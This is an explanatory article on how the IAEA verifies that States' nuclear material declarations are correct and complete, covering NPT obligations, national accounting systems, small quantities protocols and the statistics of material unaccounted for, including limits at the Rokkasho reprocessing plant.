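# How the IAEA checks that nuclear declarations are correct and complete, and what this suggests for AI training

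## What a State declares and the two questions asked about it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that States do not use it to make weapons. In a declaration in November 1945, before the Agency existed, the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", but admitted that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes what followed. Members of the United Nations could not agree on a control body in 1946, so exporting countries made their own agreements with buyers. A State that bought a reactor or uranium declared that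 it would use it peacefully, and some sellers sent inspectors to check. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, States founded the IAEA in 1957, and the sellers began to hand their inspections over to it.

IAEA safeguards are the measures the agency uses to verify that nuclear material and technology stay in peaceful use. In 2025, its staff made nearly 3,000 verification visits, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

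At first the Agency safeguarded only particular items, beginning in 1959 with the JRR-3 research reactor in Japan, which ran on Canadian uranium. Each agreement listed the items that a State had promised to use peacefully, and inspectors checked those items. The State could lawfully hold other nuclear material that the Agency never saw, so it was generally not the Agency's job to check whether the list left anything out.

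### What the treaty requires

That changed with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force on 5 March 1970. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the five members that meet this definition. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon State.

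In Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, reproduced by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), each non-nuclear-weapon State promises not to receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices from anyone, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. To make this promise checkable, Article III.1 requires the State to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere.

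The State carries out this duty through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. A committee open to all IAEA members worked out the model text, INFCIRC/153, in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971. A State that signs such an agreement reports what nuclear material it has, where it keeps the material and how the stock changes, and it describes the plants that store, process or use it. The Agency takes on a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of that material. The word "all" appears in both the State's commitment and the Agency's, and it is the basis for the second question, whether the declaration is complete.

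A declaration can be complete without covering everything nuclear in a country. The comprehensive agreement does not cover ore in a mine, and its full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material, so a non-nuclear-weapon State may take material out of ordinary safeguards for a use such as fueling a submarine reactor. The State must first agree the arrangements with the IAEA, and its promise not to make nuclear weapons still covers the material. Carlson and colleagues report that no State had used this provision as of 2020.

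The five nuclear-weapon States have different duties. Under Article I they may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon State to get them. Like every other member, they may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon State for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. The treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards at home, but each has done so through a voluntary offer agreement. The State lists civilian plants that it is willing to open, the IAEA selects some of them, and the State remains free to withdraw material or whole plants. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the offers were partly meant to allay concerns that inspection would put the nuclear industries of non-nuclear-weapon States at a commercial disadvantage. The offers also gave the Agency practice at advanced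 plants, though it usually cut this work first when its budget was tight.

So the IAEA can conclude much less about the five. In its statement for 2025, summarised in elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, it concluded that material under safeguards at the selected plants had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. It made no claim about the rest of these countries' nuclear material, and such a claim would make no sense for a State with a weapons arsenal.

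Comprehensive agreements are now nearly universal elsewhere. According to the same statement, 182 States had one in force in 2025. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists only four non-nuclear-armed States without one in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

### The materials, and how much of them matters

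Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons can split. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The product is called low-enriched uranium if that share is below 20% and highly enriched uranium if it is 20% or more. The leftover material, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does, is called depleted uranium. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors produce it when uranium-238 nuclei capture neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, become plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. The IAEA classes plutonium and highly enriched uranium as direct use material because a weapon-maker could use them without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor.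 Natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium are classed as indirect use material because they would need more processing first.

The IAEA plans its inspections around two numbers for each material. The significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount. The values below are from Carlson and colleagues.

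| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium | One month if separated, three months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if separated, three months in spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 (bred from thorium) | 8 kg of uranium-233 | One month if separated, three months in spent fuel |
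| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

For enriched uranium, a significant quantity counts only the uranium-235 in the material. Uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235 in about 28 kg of uranium, while uranium enriched to 4% contains 75 kg in 1,875 kg. A significant quantity allows for the material that a weapon-maker would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass, the least amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

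The timeliness goals are based roughly on how long a State would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the State has already built and tested every conversion plant and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would then need only seven to ten days, so a State could finish the parts well before a one-month detection goal fell due. Meeting the goal therefore does not guarantee a warning before the parts exist. The Agency relies instead on the risk of early detection to deter a State from trying.

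### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the items and quantities it lists are accurate. It is complete if it includes everything the State had to declare.

Suppose that a State reports 100 kg of separated plutonium at one plant. Inspectors go there, measure the stock and find 100 kg. The declaration is correct. The State also keeps 20 kg in a building that it has never mentioned. The declaration is still correct, but it is incomplete, and the missing 20 kg amounts to two and a half significant quantities. If the inspectors had found only 92 kg at the plant, the declaration would have been incorrect by one significant quantity, whatever the State was or was not hiding elsewhere. (Real measurements are never exact, so inspectors must also judge how much material unaccounted for, the gap between the books and the physical stock, they can put down to error.)

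Better scales at the plant would not reveal the 20 kg. An inspector checking correctness starts from the State's statement that a given amount of a given material is in a given place. There is no such statement for an undeclared stock, so an inspector checking completeness has to work out what traces the stock would leave, and then whether anyone has looked hard enough for their absence to mean something. This is why the IAEA promises credible rather than absolute assurance. Some States have disputed that a comprehensive agreement lets the Agency ask about completeness, though its governing board has upheld that authority since the early 1990s.

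The IAEA can also hardly begin to answer either question for some States. A State with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures in its agreement. Under the original 1974 text, such a State need not send an initial report of its material or admit inspectors. The IAEA's board called this a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about States that keep the old text. It counted 15 such States in its account of 2024, and elbalad.news reported 11 by the end of 2025.

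### Three routes to a weapon

A State that plans to break its promise not to build nuclear weapons has to get at least one significant quantity of suitable material. It can take declared material, make undeclared material at a declared plant, or build a fuel cycle that the IAEA doesn't know about. The IAEA has a matching objective for each of these routes in every State with a comprehensive agreement.

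**Diverting declared material.** The State removes plutonium or uranium that is already on its books, either a significant quantity at once (abrupt diversion) or a little at a time until the amounts add up (protracted diversion). It then has to hide the gap. The IAEA lists the methods it expects: false records that overstate shipments or understate production, dummy fuel assemblies, material borrowed from another plant during inspections, and interference with cameras or seals. The State's declaration is then incorrect, because it must go on declaring material that is no longer there. Inspectors are unlikely to see the material being removed, but they do not have to show where it went, because INFCIRC/153 counts removal "for purposes unknown" as diversion. Carlson and colleagues stress the importance of this wording. Without it, the Agency would have to prove that the missing material had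 gone into a weapon, which it could seldom do.

**Making undeclared material at a declared plant.** In the standard example, a reactor operator puts undeclared uranium targets in or around the core, leaves them there while some of the uranium turns into plutonium, and then removes them. Every declared fuel assembly is still in place and the stated quantities are all true, so an inspector who only counted fuel would find nothing wrong. The State's declaration is correct but incomplete, because it omits both the targets and the plutonium. However, inspectors already visit the plant and can compare what it does with what the State has declared, which makes this route much easier to police than a secret site.

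**Running a clandestine fuel cycle.** The State obtains undeclared uranium and processes it in undeclared plants. If nothing passes between these plants and the declared ones, the declared accounts can be entirely accurate and give no hint of the programme, so only a check of completeness could reveal it. The IAEA recognised this possibility when it designed comprehensive safeguards in the 1970s, but largely set it aside. It thought that inspectors could not detect a wholly separate programme with the methods of the time, and that governments would not accept "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" in search of hidden plants. It relied instead on other States, which had intelligence services and might pass on what they found. This was defensible given the tools available, but it meant that the IAEA depended on others to detect the most complete form of cheating.

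A programme can combine routes. The IAEA gives the example of a State that diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at a secret location. Inspectors who kept close track of the spent fuel could detect that programme at its first step, even if they never found the secret location. If the State had instead started with undeclared uranium in undeclared plants, no declared material would have been missing for them to detect.

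## National accounting systems and the reports they send

Each State, rather than the IAEA, keeps the accounts of its nuclear material. Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires each State to set up and maintain a system to account for and control all its safeguarded material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, and its staff must make their own measurements and observations to do so. The IAEA calls the national system an SSAC ("State system of accounting for and control of nuclear material") and a regional one an RSAC.

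Under the older item-by-item safeguards, the State and the IAEA agreed on a set of records for each plant, and nobody had to combine them. Once an agreement covered all the material in a country, somebody had to keep a national total. The IAEA was poorly suited to this. Its verification visits in 2025 covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to elbalad.news, an average of about two visits each. Material moves through a busy plant every day, and only people who work there can record it as it moves. A government can also license operators and fine them or shut them down for keeping poor records, whereas the IAEA has no power over private companies.

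INFCIRC/153 leaves some tension between using the State's work and checking it. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and avoid unnecessarily duplicating the State's accounting, while paragraph 7 requires independent measurement. In practice, the IAEA audits the State's figures by testing some of them, and it considers the quality of the State's system when deciding how much to test.

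The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear accounting to financial accounting but warns that the differences are vast. One difference is that reactors consume uranium-235 and create plutonium, so a nuclear ledger needs entries for material that nobody bought or sold. Another is that a bank can state its balance to the cent, while a plant that handles powders and liquids can measure its stock only to within some error. Paragraph 32 of INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the national system to estimate that error as well as the quantities.

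### One shipment of fuel

Suppose the operator of a power reactor in one non-nuclear-weapon State buys 40 fuel assemblies from a fabrication plant in another. Each assembly holds 460 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, so the shipment contains 18,400 kg of uranium, including 736 kg of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities.

INFCIRC/153 requires advance notice of any international transfer above one effective kilogram, a unit that weights nuclear material by its usefulness for weapons. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A shipment of 18,400 kg of uranium enriched to 4% comes to 18,400 × 0.04², or about 29 effective kilograms. The exporting State must therefore notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before the plant packs the fuel, and the importing State gives notice too. The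 exporter's notice lets inspectors check the fuel assemblies and seal the containers while the fuel is still easy to reach.

When the fuel arrives, the reactor operator counts the assemblies, compares their serial numbers with the shipping papers and enters them in the plant's accounting records. The records cover one material balance area, a zone in which the operator accounts for all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. The operator can't weigh the uranium in a finished assembly without destroying the assembly, so it usually uses the fabricator's figures. Operators of plants that receive uranium as powder or gas can weigh and sample it, and must investigate any difference between their results and the shipper's.

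The operator passes the entry to the national authority, usually a nuclear regulator or atomic energy commission. The authority checks the entry, puts it into the IAEA's format and sends it to Vienna in an inventory change report. The report identifies each batch of material and gives the quantity, the date and where the batch came from. Many authorities now submit reports through a secure web portal. By the end of June 2025, 127 States and both regional authorities had joined it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The same document mentions new software for processing declarations that still arrive on paper.

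The exporting State also reports the same 40 assemblies as a shipment, and IAEA staff match the two entries. If the exporter reports 40 and the importer 39, staff have a discrepancy to investigate before they send an inspector. An importer therefore can't hide an assembly just by falsifying its own records.

The operator then loads the fuel. Over several years, uranium-235 disappears from it and plutonium builds up, until the plutonium equals roughly 1% of the uranium's original weight. Two spent assemblies of this size would hold about 9 kg of plutonium, more than a significant quantity. The operator calculates these changes from the reactor's operating history, and the State reports them as nuclear loss and nuclear production. Nobody has measured the plutonium directly at this stage, so the accuracy of the figure depends on the calculation and the operating data, unless a reprocessing plant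 later dissolves the fuel and the plutonium can be measured.

About once a year, typically when the reactor is shut for refuelling, the operator takes stock of everything in the material balance area. The State sends the result as a physical inventory listing, which lists every batch present, and attaches it to a material balance report. That report starts from the previous stock-take, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the resulting book figure with what the operator found. The difference is the material unaccounted for. For a reactor full of intact assemblies, the comparison is mostly counting. Five missing assemblies of the fresh fuel in this example would contain 92 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity.

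A State has until 30 days after the end of the month in which a change occurs to report it to the IAEA, so it can lawfully report a change made on 1 March as late as 30 April. This delay hardly matters for low-enriched fuel, which has a timeliness goal of one year. But the goal for separated plutonium is one month, so the IAEA could miss it even if every report arrived on time. At plants that handle such material, inspectors therefore have to examine the operator's records on site.

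### The starting stock, the plant and the accident

All these reports describe changes to a stock of nuclear material, so the IAEA needs to know the starting stock. The State supplies this in its initial report, which lists all nuclear material subject to safeguards when the agreement enters into force. An omission from this report is particularly hard to correct, because every later stock-take can match records that never included the missing material.

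The initial report also leaves out uranium at stages too early for the full accounting procedures, such as the concentrate that a mill produces from ore. A State must still tell the IAEA when it imports such material or exports it to a non-nuclear-weapon State, unless the material is for a non-nuclear purpose. The comprehensive agreement alone does not require a State to report what it mines and keeps at home.

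In the design information questionnaire, the State describes the plant's location, purpose and capacity, the layout of the important equipment, the route material takes through the building and how the operator plans to measure the material. IAEA staff use the answers to draw the boundaries of the material balance areas and to choose where to measure and where to put cameras and seals. Inspectors later check the answers against the building. A State that regards some drawings as especially sensitive can keep them on its own premises and let the IAEA examine them there.

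States originally had to send the IAEA design information for a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material entered it. By then a State could have built most of the plant without telling the IAEA. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked for the information as soon as a State decides to build. This rule, known as modified Code 3.1, now appears in the detailed arrangements that accompany the safeguards agreements.

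A State must send a special report without delay if it believes that it may have lost more material than an agreed limit, or if damage to a building or container has made unauthorised removal possible. By June 2026, Iran had still not produced the reports that the IAEA requested on its affected plants, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a four-country statement published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO.

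| Document | What the State reports | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All material subject to safeguards at the start | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| Design information questionnaire | The plant's purpose, layout and accounting methods | On the decision to build, under modified Code 3.1 |
| Inventory change report | Receipts, shipments, production and losses | 30 days after the end of the month of the change |
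| Material balance report, with physical inventory listing | The stock-take and its comparison with the books | 30 days after the stock-take |
| Special report | A possible loss, or damage that could allow removal | Without delay |

### Euratom and ABACC

In most countries, a single national authority acts as the intermediary between the plants and the IAEA. Two groups of States also have a regional body in this role.

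The members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) signed its founding treaty in 1957, before the NPT existed, and the European Commission has run a safeguards inspectorate under it ever since. Operators throughout the European Union report directly to the Commission, which passes the accounts of the 26 non-nuclear-weapon members to the IAEA. The Commission also inspects civil material in France, the one member with nuclear weapons. Unlike the IAEA, it can put an offending company under outside administration for up to four months or take away its nuclear material, under Article 83 of the Euratom treaty.

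Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991, when neither had joined the NPT and each had reason to worry about the other's nuclear programme. ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows its inspectors from the two national authorities, with each country's inspectors checking the other's plants. Under an agreement with both countries that entered into force in 1994, ABACC and the IAEA must each reach their own conclusions.

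Regional bodies give the IAEA a second set of trained inspectors who do not answer to the government whose plants they visit. These inspectors might catch violations by a member State as well as by operators, whereas a national authority can at best catch its own operators. Regional bodies also supply equipment and methods. The IAEA and the European Commission jointly developed one of the IAEA's main programs for reviewing monitoring data, and inspectors have been trying out a method named after ABACC for sampling uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment.

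Sharing work can also lead both inspectorates to make the same mistake. If they read the same camera or rely on the same sample, anyone who tampered with it would deceive both. Another risk is that members of a regional body might collude. Argentina and Brazil watch each other closely because they were once rivals, but that reason would disappear if their governments decided to cheat together. Europe's regional body has many more members, so such a conspiracy is harder to imagine there, though members might still prefer to settle an embarrassing case among themselves. The IAEA can save effort by coordinating inspections with a regional body, but it must take enough measurements of its own to be able to reach a different conclusion.

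### Where the accounts fail

The most common weakness is probably lack of capacity. The IAEA acknowledges that its effectiveness depends "to a large extent" on the national and regional systems and on how well the authorities cooperate. Some authorities consist of a few officials who also have other duties. If they report an inventory change late or enter a wrong weight, the IAEA's books no longer match the plant's, and inspectors spend their visit resolving a clerical error that at first looks just like missing material.

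The IAEA tries to fix this with training. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 people from 147 States. Its COMPASS programme, which gives national authorities tailored help, worked with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana in the same period. The help included two reviews of safeguards regulations and a mock inspection. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that COMPASS had completed its first regular cycle. These figures measure activity and give little indication of whether the accounts improved.

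Independence is a harder problem, because INFCIRC/153 does not require it. Paragraph 32 lists what a national system must provide for, from measurements and stock-takes to procedures for making sure that the accounting works properly, but the list does not include separation between the authority and the operators. In a country with one research reactor, the atomic energy commission may own the reactor, employ its staff and keep the national accounts. Its officials would then be reporting their colleagues' errors, and perhaps their own, to the IAEA. Even a separate regulator may depend on the operator's figures if it has no instruments or laboratory to check them.

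Training and independence do not help if the government itself wants to cheat. A national system protects a government against thieves and careless companies, but the plant manager, the regulator and the official who sends the reports may all take orders from that government. It can tell them all to record the same false figure, so agreement among their records would not show that the figure is correct.

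Even a dishonest State's reports are useful, because the IAEA can compare them with its suppliers' reports and the operating history of its reactors. A false figure for imported fuel would have to be consistent with both. Neither comparison would reveal a wholly secret fuel cycle, so national accounting is much more useful for checking correctness than completeness.

### Small quantities protocols

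Small quantities protocols spare States with hardly any nuclear material most of the reporting, which would be a lot of work for little purpose. According to the IAEA, 86 States had a protocol with the revised text by mid-2025 and 13 still had the original, so more than half of all States with comprehensive agreements have such a protocol.

Under the original text, a State qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility and held less than certain limits, including 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined (with the uranium weighted by its enrichment), 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. The natural uranium and thorium limits each equal one significant quantity, so a State could hold almost a full significant quantity of natural uranium without having to send the IAEA regular accounts.

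The original arrangement is circular because it requires no initial report and no inspections. A State does not have to report because it has little material, but the IAEA has only the State's word that it has little. Most of the States concerned very likely have almost no material, but the IAEA cannot confirm this, so it draws no conclusion about them.

The exemption can also outlast the circumstances that justified it. While Saudi Arabia was building a research reactor near Riyadh, it kept its original protocol, which required it to notify the IAEA only six months before nuclear material was due to enter the reactor. The protocol was rescinded during the year to June 2025, which brought the full reporting rules into effect.

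The revised text of 2005 closes most of these gaps. It excludes any State that has or plans a nuclear facility, requires the initial report again and allows inspections. The IAEA cannot impose it, though, because each State has to agree to the change. According to elbalad.news, four States agreed in 2025 (Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia), which left 11 with the original text. In a statement to the IAEA's board, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU urged the remaining States to update their protocols or give them up.

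## Closing the material balance and judging what is unaccounted for

States with small quantities protocols have almost nothing to measure. At the other extreme, a few plants handle tonnes of plutonium as powder or solution, and even an honest and careful operator's records will never match the stock exactly.

The operator of a plant does the same sum at every stock-take, for each material balance area. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* sets it out as follows:

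MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases since then, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. A positive MUF means the operator found less than the book inventory, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. The PE of one period becomes the PB of the next.

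An imaginary plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide powder. It begins the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, so it should have 80 kg left. At the stock-take, staff find 78 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is (60 + 400 − 380) − 78 = 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity. Whether the 2 kg is a concern depends on how well the plant can measure its plutonium.

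### Items and bulk material

The operator of a power reactor only has to count whole fuel assemblies, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other result points to a clerical mistake or a missing assembly and has to be investigated.

At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA expects MUF to differ from zero. Every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off, and some material escapes measurement altogether. Powder clings to the inside of gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and solution stays behind in pipes and pumps. At a reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so the analysis missed any plutonium in undissolved specks of fuel. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that those specks probably added to the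 plant's discrepancies. A bulk plant that reported a MUF of exactly zero every year would actually be suspicious, because it would suggest that someone was adjusting the figures. (An account of AI computing would raise the same difficulty if it covered use as well as hardware, since an inspector can count chips but has to estimate the operations they performed.)

For each type of bulk plant, the IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a balance, given as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material. If errors follow a bell curve, about two results in three fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

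| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

### How the errors add up

MUF combines four measured quantities, each with its own error. If those errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add:

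σ²(MUF) = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

The formula for MUF subtracts Y and PE, but their variances are added, because an error in a subtracted figure distorts the result as much as an error in an added one.

Each term contains random and systematic errors. A random error changes from one measurement to the next, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. A systematic error, such as that of a badly calibrated scale, pushes every measurement the same way. If a plant receives n batches of m kilograms each, with a relative random error r and a relative systematic error s, then:

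σ²(X) = n(rm)² + (snm)²

The random part of the standard deviation therefore grows only with the square root of the number of batches, while the systematic part grows in direct proportion to that number.

Suppose the 400 kg in the example arrives in 200 cans of 2 kg, each measured with a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.3%. The random error is 20 g on one can and 20 g × √200, or about 0.28 kg, over all 200. The systematic error is 6 g on one can, but it adds up to 1.2 kg over all 200, about four times the random error.

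If the 380 kg that leaves the plant has the same percentage errors, measured with separate instruments, and the two stock-takes have standard deviations of 0.5 kg and 0.6 kg, the variances add up to about 3.5 kg². The standard deviation of MUF is then about 1.9 kg, close to the 0.5% the IAEA expects at a plutonium fuel plant. The 2 kg gap is about one standard deviation, so it is unremarkable.

If the plant used one scale for everything, most of the systematic error would cancel, because the scale would overstate deliveries and shipments alike. Much less of the error cancels at a reprocessing plant, which receives spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and ships purified plutonium. Its staff have to measure very different materials at the start and end of the process.

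If the imaginary plant handled ten times as much plutonium a year, in the same cans and with the same instruments and stock-take errors, the standard deviation would rise from 1.9 kg to about 17 kg, nearly all of it from systematic errors. In *Improved Material Accounting for Plutonium Processing Facilities*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, McSween, Johnston and colleagues (1975) concluded that systematic errors would be the main limit on accounting in the large commercial plants then being planned, and they called for better calibration.

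### False alarms and missed losses

Inspectors need a threshold above which they treat a MUF as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real losses but also leads them to accuse more honest operators.

At an honest plant, MUF scatters around zero with standard deviation σ. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645σ above the centre, so a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm in one balance out of twenty. Suppose now that someone has removed an amount L. MUF then scatters around L. If L equals the threshold, half the results fall below it, and inspectors have only an even chance of noticing. For a 95% chance, L has to lie another 1.645σ above the threshold:

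minimum detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

At the small imaginary plant, this comes to 6.2 kg, which is below the 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium. At the plant with ten times the throughput, it comes to about 55 kg, nearly seven significant quantities.

The two percentages date from 1977, when the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a group of outside experts that advises the IAEA, proposed goals of a 90 to 95% detection probability and a false alarm rate below 5%. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the group offered these as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the Agency accepted them on that basis. Most of the criticism described below treats them as a standard the Agency ought to meet.

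Better detection with the same instruments means more false alarms. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, note that a false alarm interrupts production, and that operators who get too many may start to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had earlier argued for accepting more false alarms. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), he compared plutonium plants with airports, where people put up with far more false alarms after the September 2001 attacks than before.

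### Miller's calculation for Rokkasho

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1% is plutonium. In 1990, while the plant was still a plan, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much plutonium could disappear from it unnoticed. Lyman reports his method, which used the IAEA's own formula:

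E = 3.29 × δ × A

E is the minimum loss that accounting can be expected to detect, δ is the relative uncertainty of the measurements and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stock-takes. Miller put δ at 1%, assumed one stock-take a year and got an E of 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. This implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg and a standard deviation of about 75 kg.

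With those numbers, the alarm threshold would be about 123 kg. If no plutonium had been removed, the chance of an alarm in a given year would be 5%. If someone had removed 8 kg, the chance would be about 6%. Inspectors could lower the threshold until they had a 95% chance of catching an 8 kg loss, but then about 94% of balances with no loss would also set off an alarm. Tolerating more false alarms, as Lyman argues for, therefore would not make an annual balance a useful test for an 8 kg loss at a plant this size. Only better measurements or less plutonium per balance could do that.

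Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, has largely conceded the point. Kuperman and colleagues quote her estimate that a 1% uncertainty on about 8,000 kg of plutonium is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. That is a single standard deviation, so comparing it with Miller's figure requires multiplying it by 3.29, which gives about 263 kg. Johnson also acknowledged in 2006 that the plant would fall far short of the detection goal even with an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8%, for which the formula gives 184 to 211 kg. Reaching 8 kg would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%.

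The Agency had previously used a weaker standard that took such limits into account. Under its "accountancy verification goal", it asked only whether accounting could detect a loss of size E, however large E was. The revised inspection criteria of 1991 did not include the term. Some people saw the omission as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects it also helped hide how poor the results were.

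Lyman also argues that measurement has hardly improved, because the IAEA's expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing was 1% in both 1990 and 2001. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary still gives 1%. But the unchanged figure is weak evidence, because the IAEA says it set these values in the 1970s from operating experience at the time, and it regularly updates a separate list of targets for individual measurements. Johnson's range of 0.7 to 0.8% suggests some improvement, but far less than the plant would need.

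Miller's figure is still a forecast, because nobody has yet been able to compare it with a normal year at full capacity at Rokkasho. The plant was in start-up testing in 2005, and in 2014 Kuperman and colleagues expected commercial operation in 2016. In 2024 its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion again, to the year ending in March 2027.

### Closing the balance more often

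One remedy is to take stock more often, so that less plutonium passes through in each period. McSween and colleagues recommended at least quarterly balances for the part of a reprocessing plant that separates plutonium. By Miller's formula, a quarterly balance at Rokkasho would reduce the minimum detectable loss to about 62 kg, and a weekly one to less than 5 kg. These figures leave out errors in the stock-takes themselves. Miller concluded that weekly balances could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity.

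However, a full stock-take at a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to prepare, clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve any anomalies. A plant that did this weekly would have no time to produce anything. Near-real-time accountancy instead estimates the stock while the plant runs. Instruments record the level and density of solution in the tanks, laboratories or monitors supply the plutonium concentration, and a computer closes a provisional balance every few days or weeks.

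The estimate can only be as accurate as those instruments. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6% for one monitoring system at Rokkasho, which measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium. If such a system measured 130 kg of plutonium, a 6% error would be about 8 kg.

Near-real-time accountancy had mixed results at Tokai, an older and smaller Japanese reprocessing plant. According to Ehinger and Johnson, engineers there began to study it in 1978, but the plant did not adopt it until 1991. Inspectors could then assess the monthly MUF more quickly, and they found the records of solution moving between tanks very valuable. But the software was awkward, and the results needed regular interpretation. The operator also lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors, which are needed to calculate σ. Some of the stock was in pipes, pumps and evaporators where no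 instrument could measure it, and the operator had to collect readings for the whole process at a single declared cut-off time while material was still moving through it.

Frequent balances are also much better at revealing abrupt losses than slow ones. A thief who took 150 g of plutonium a week from Rokkasho would have nearly 8 kg after a year, but the weekly standard deviation would be at least 1.4 kg, so the loss wouldn't stand out in any single week. Adding up the weekly results doesn't help, because each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock. The errors in the intermediate stock-takes cancel, and the total is the annual MUF, with a year of systematic error in it. Steady theft might show up as a long run of small positive results, but a scale with a steady bias would produce the same pattern.

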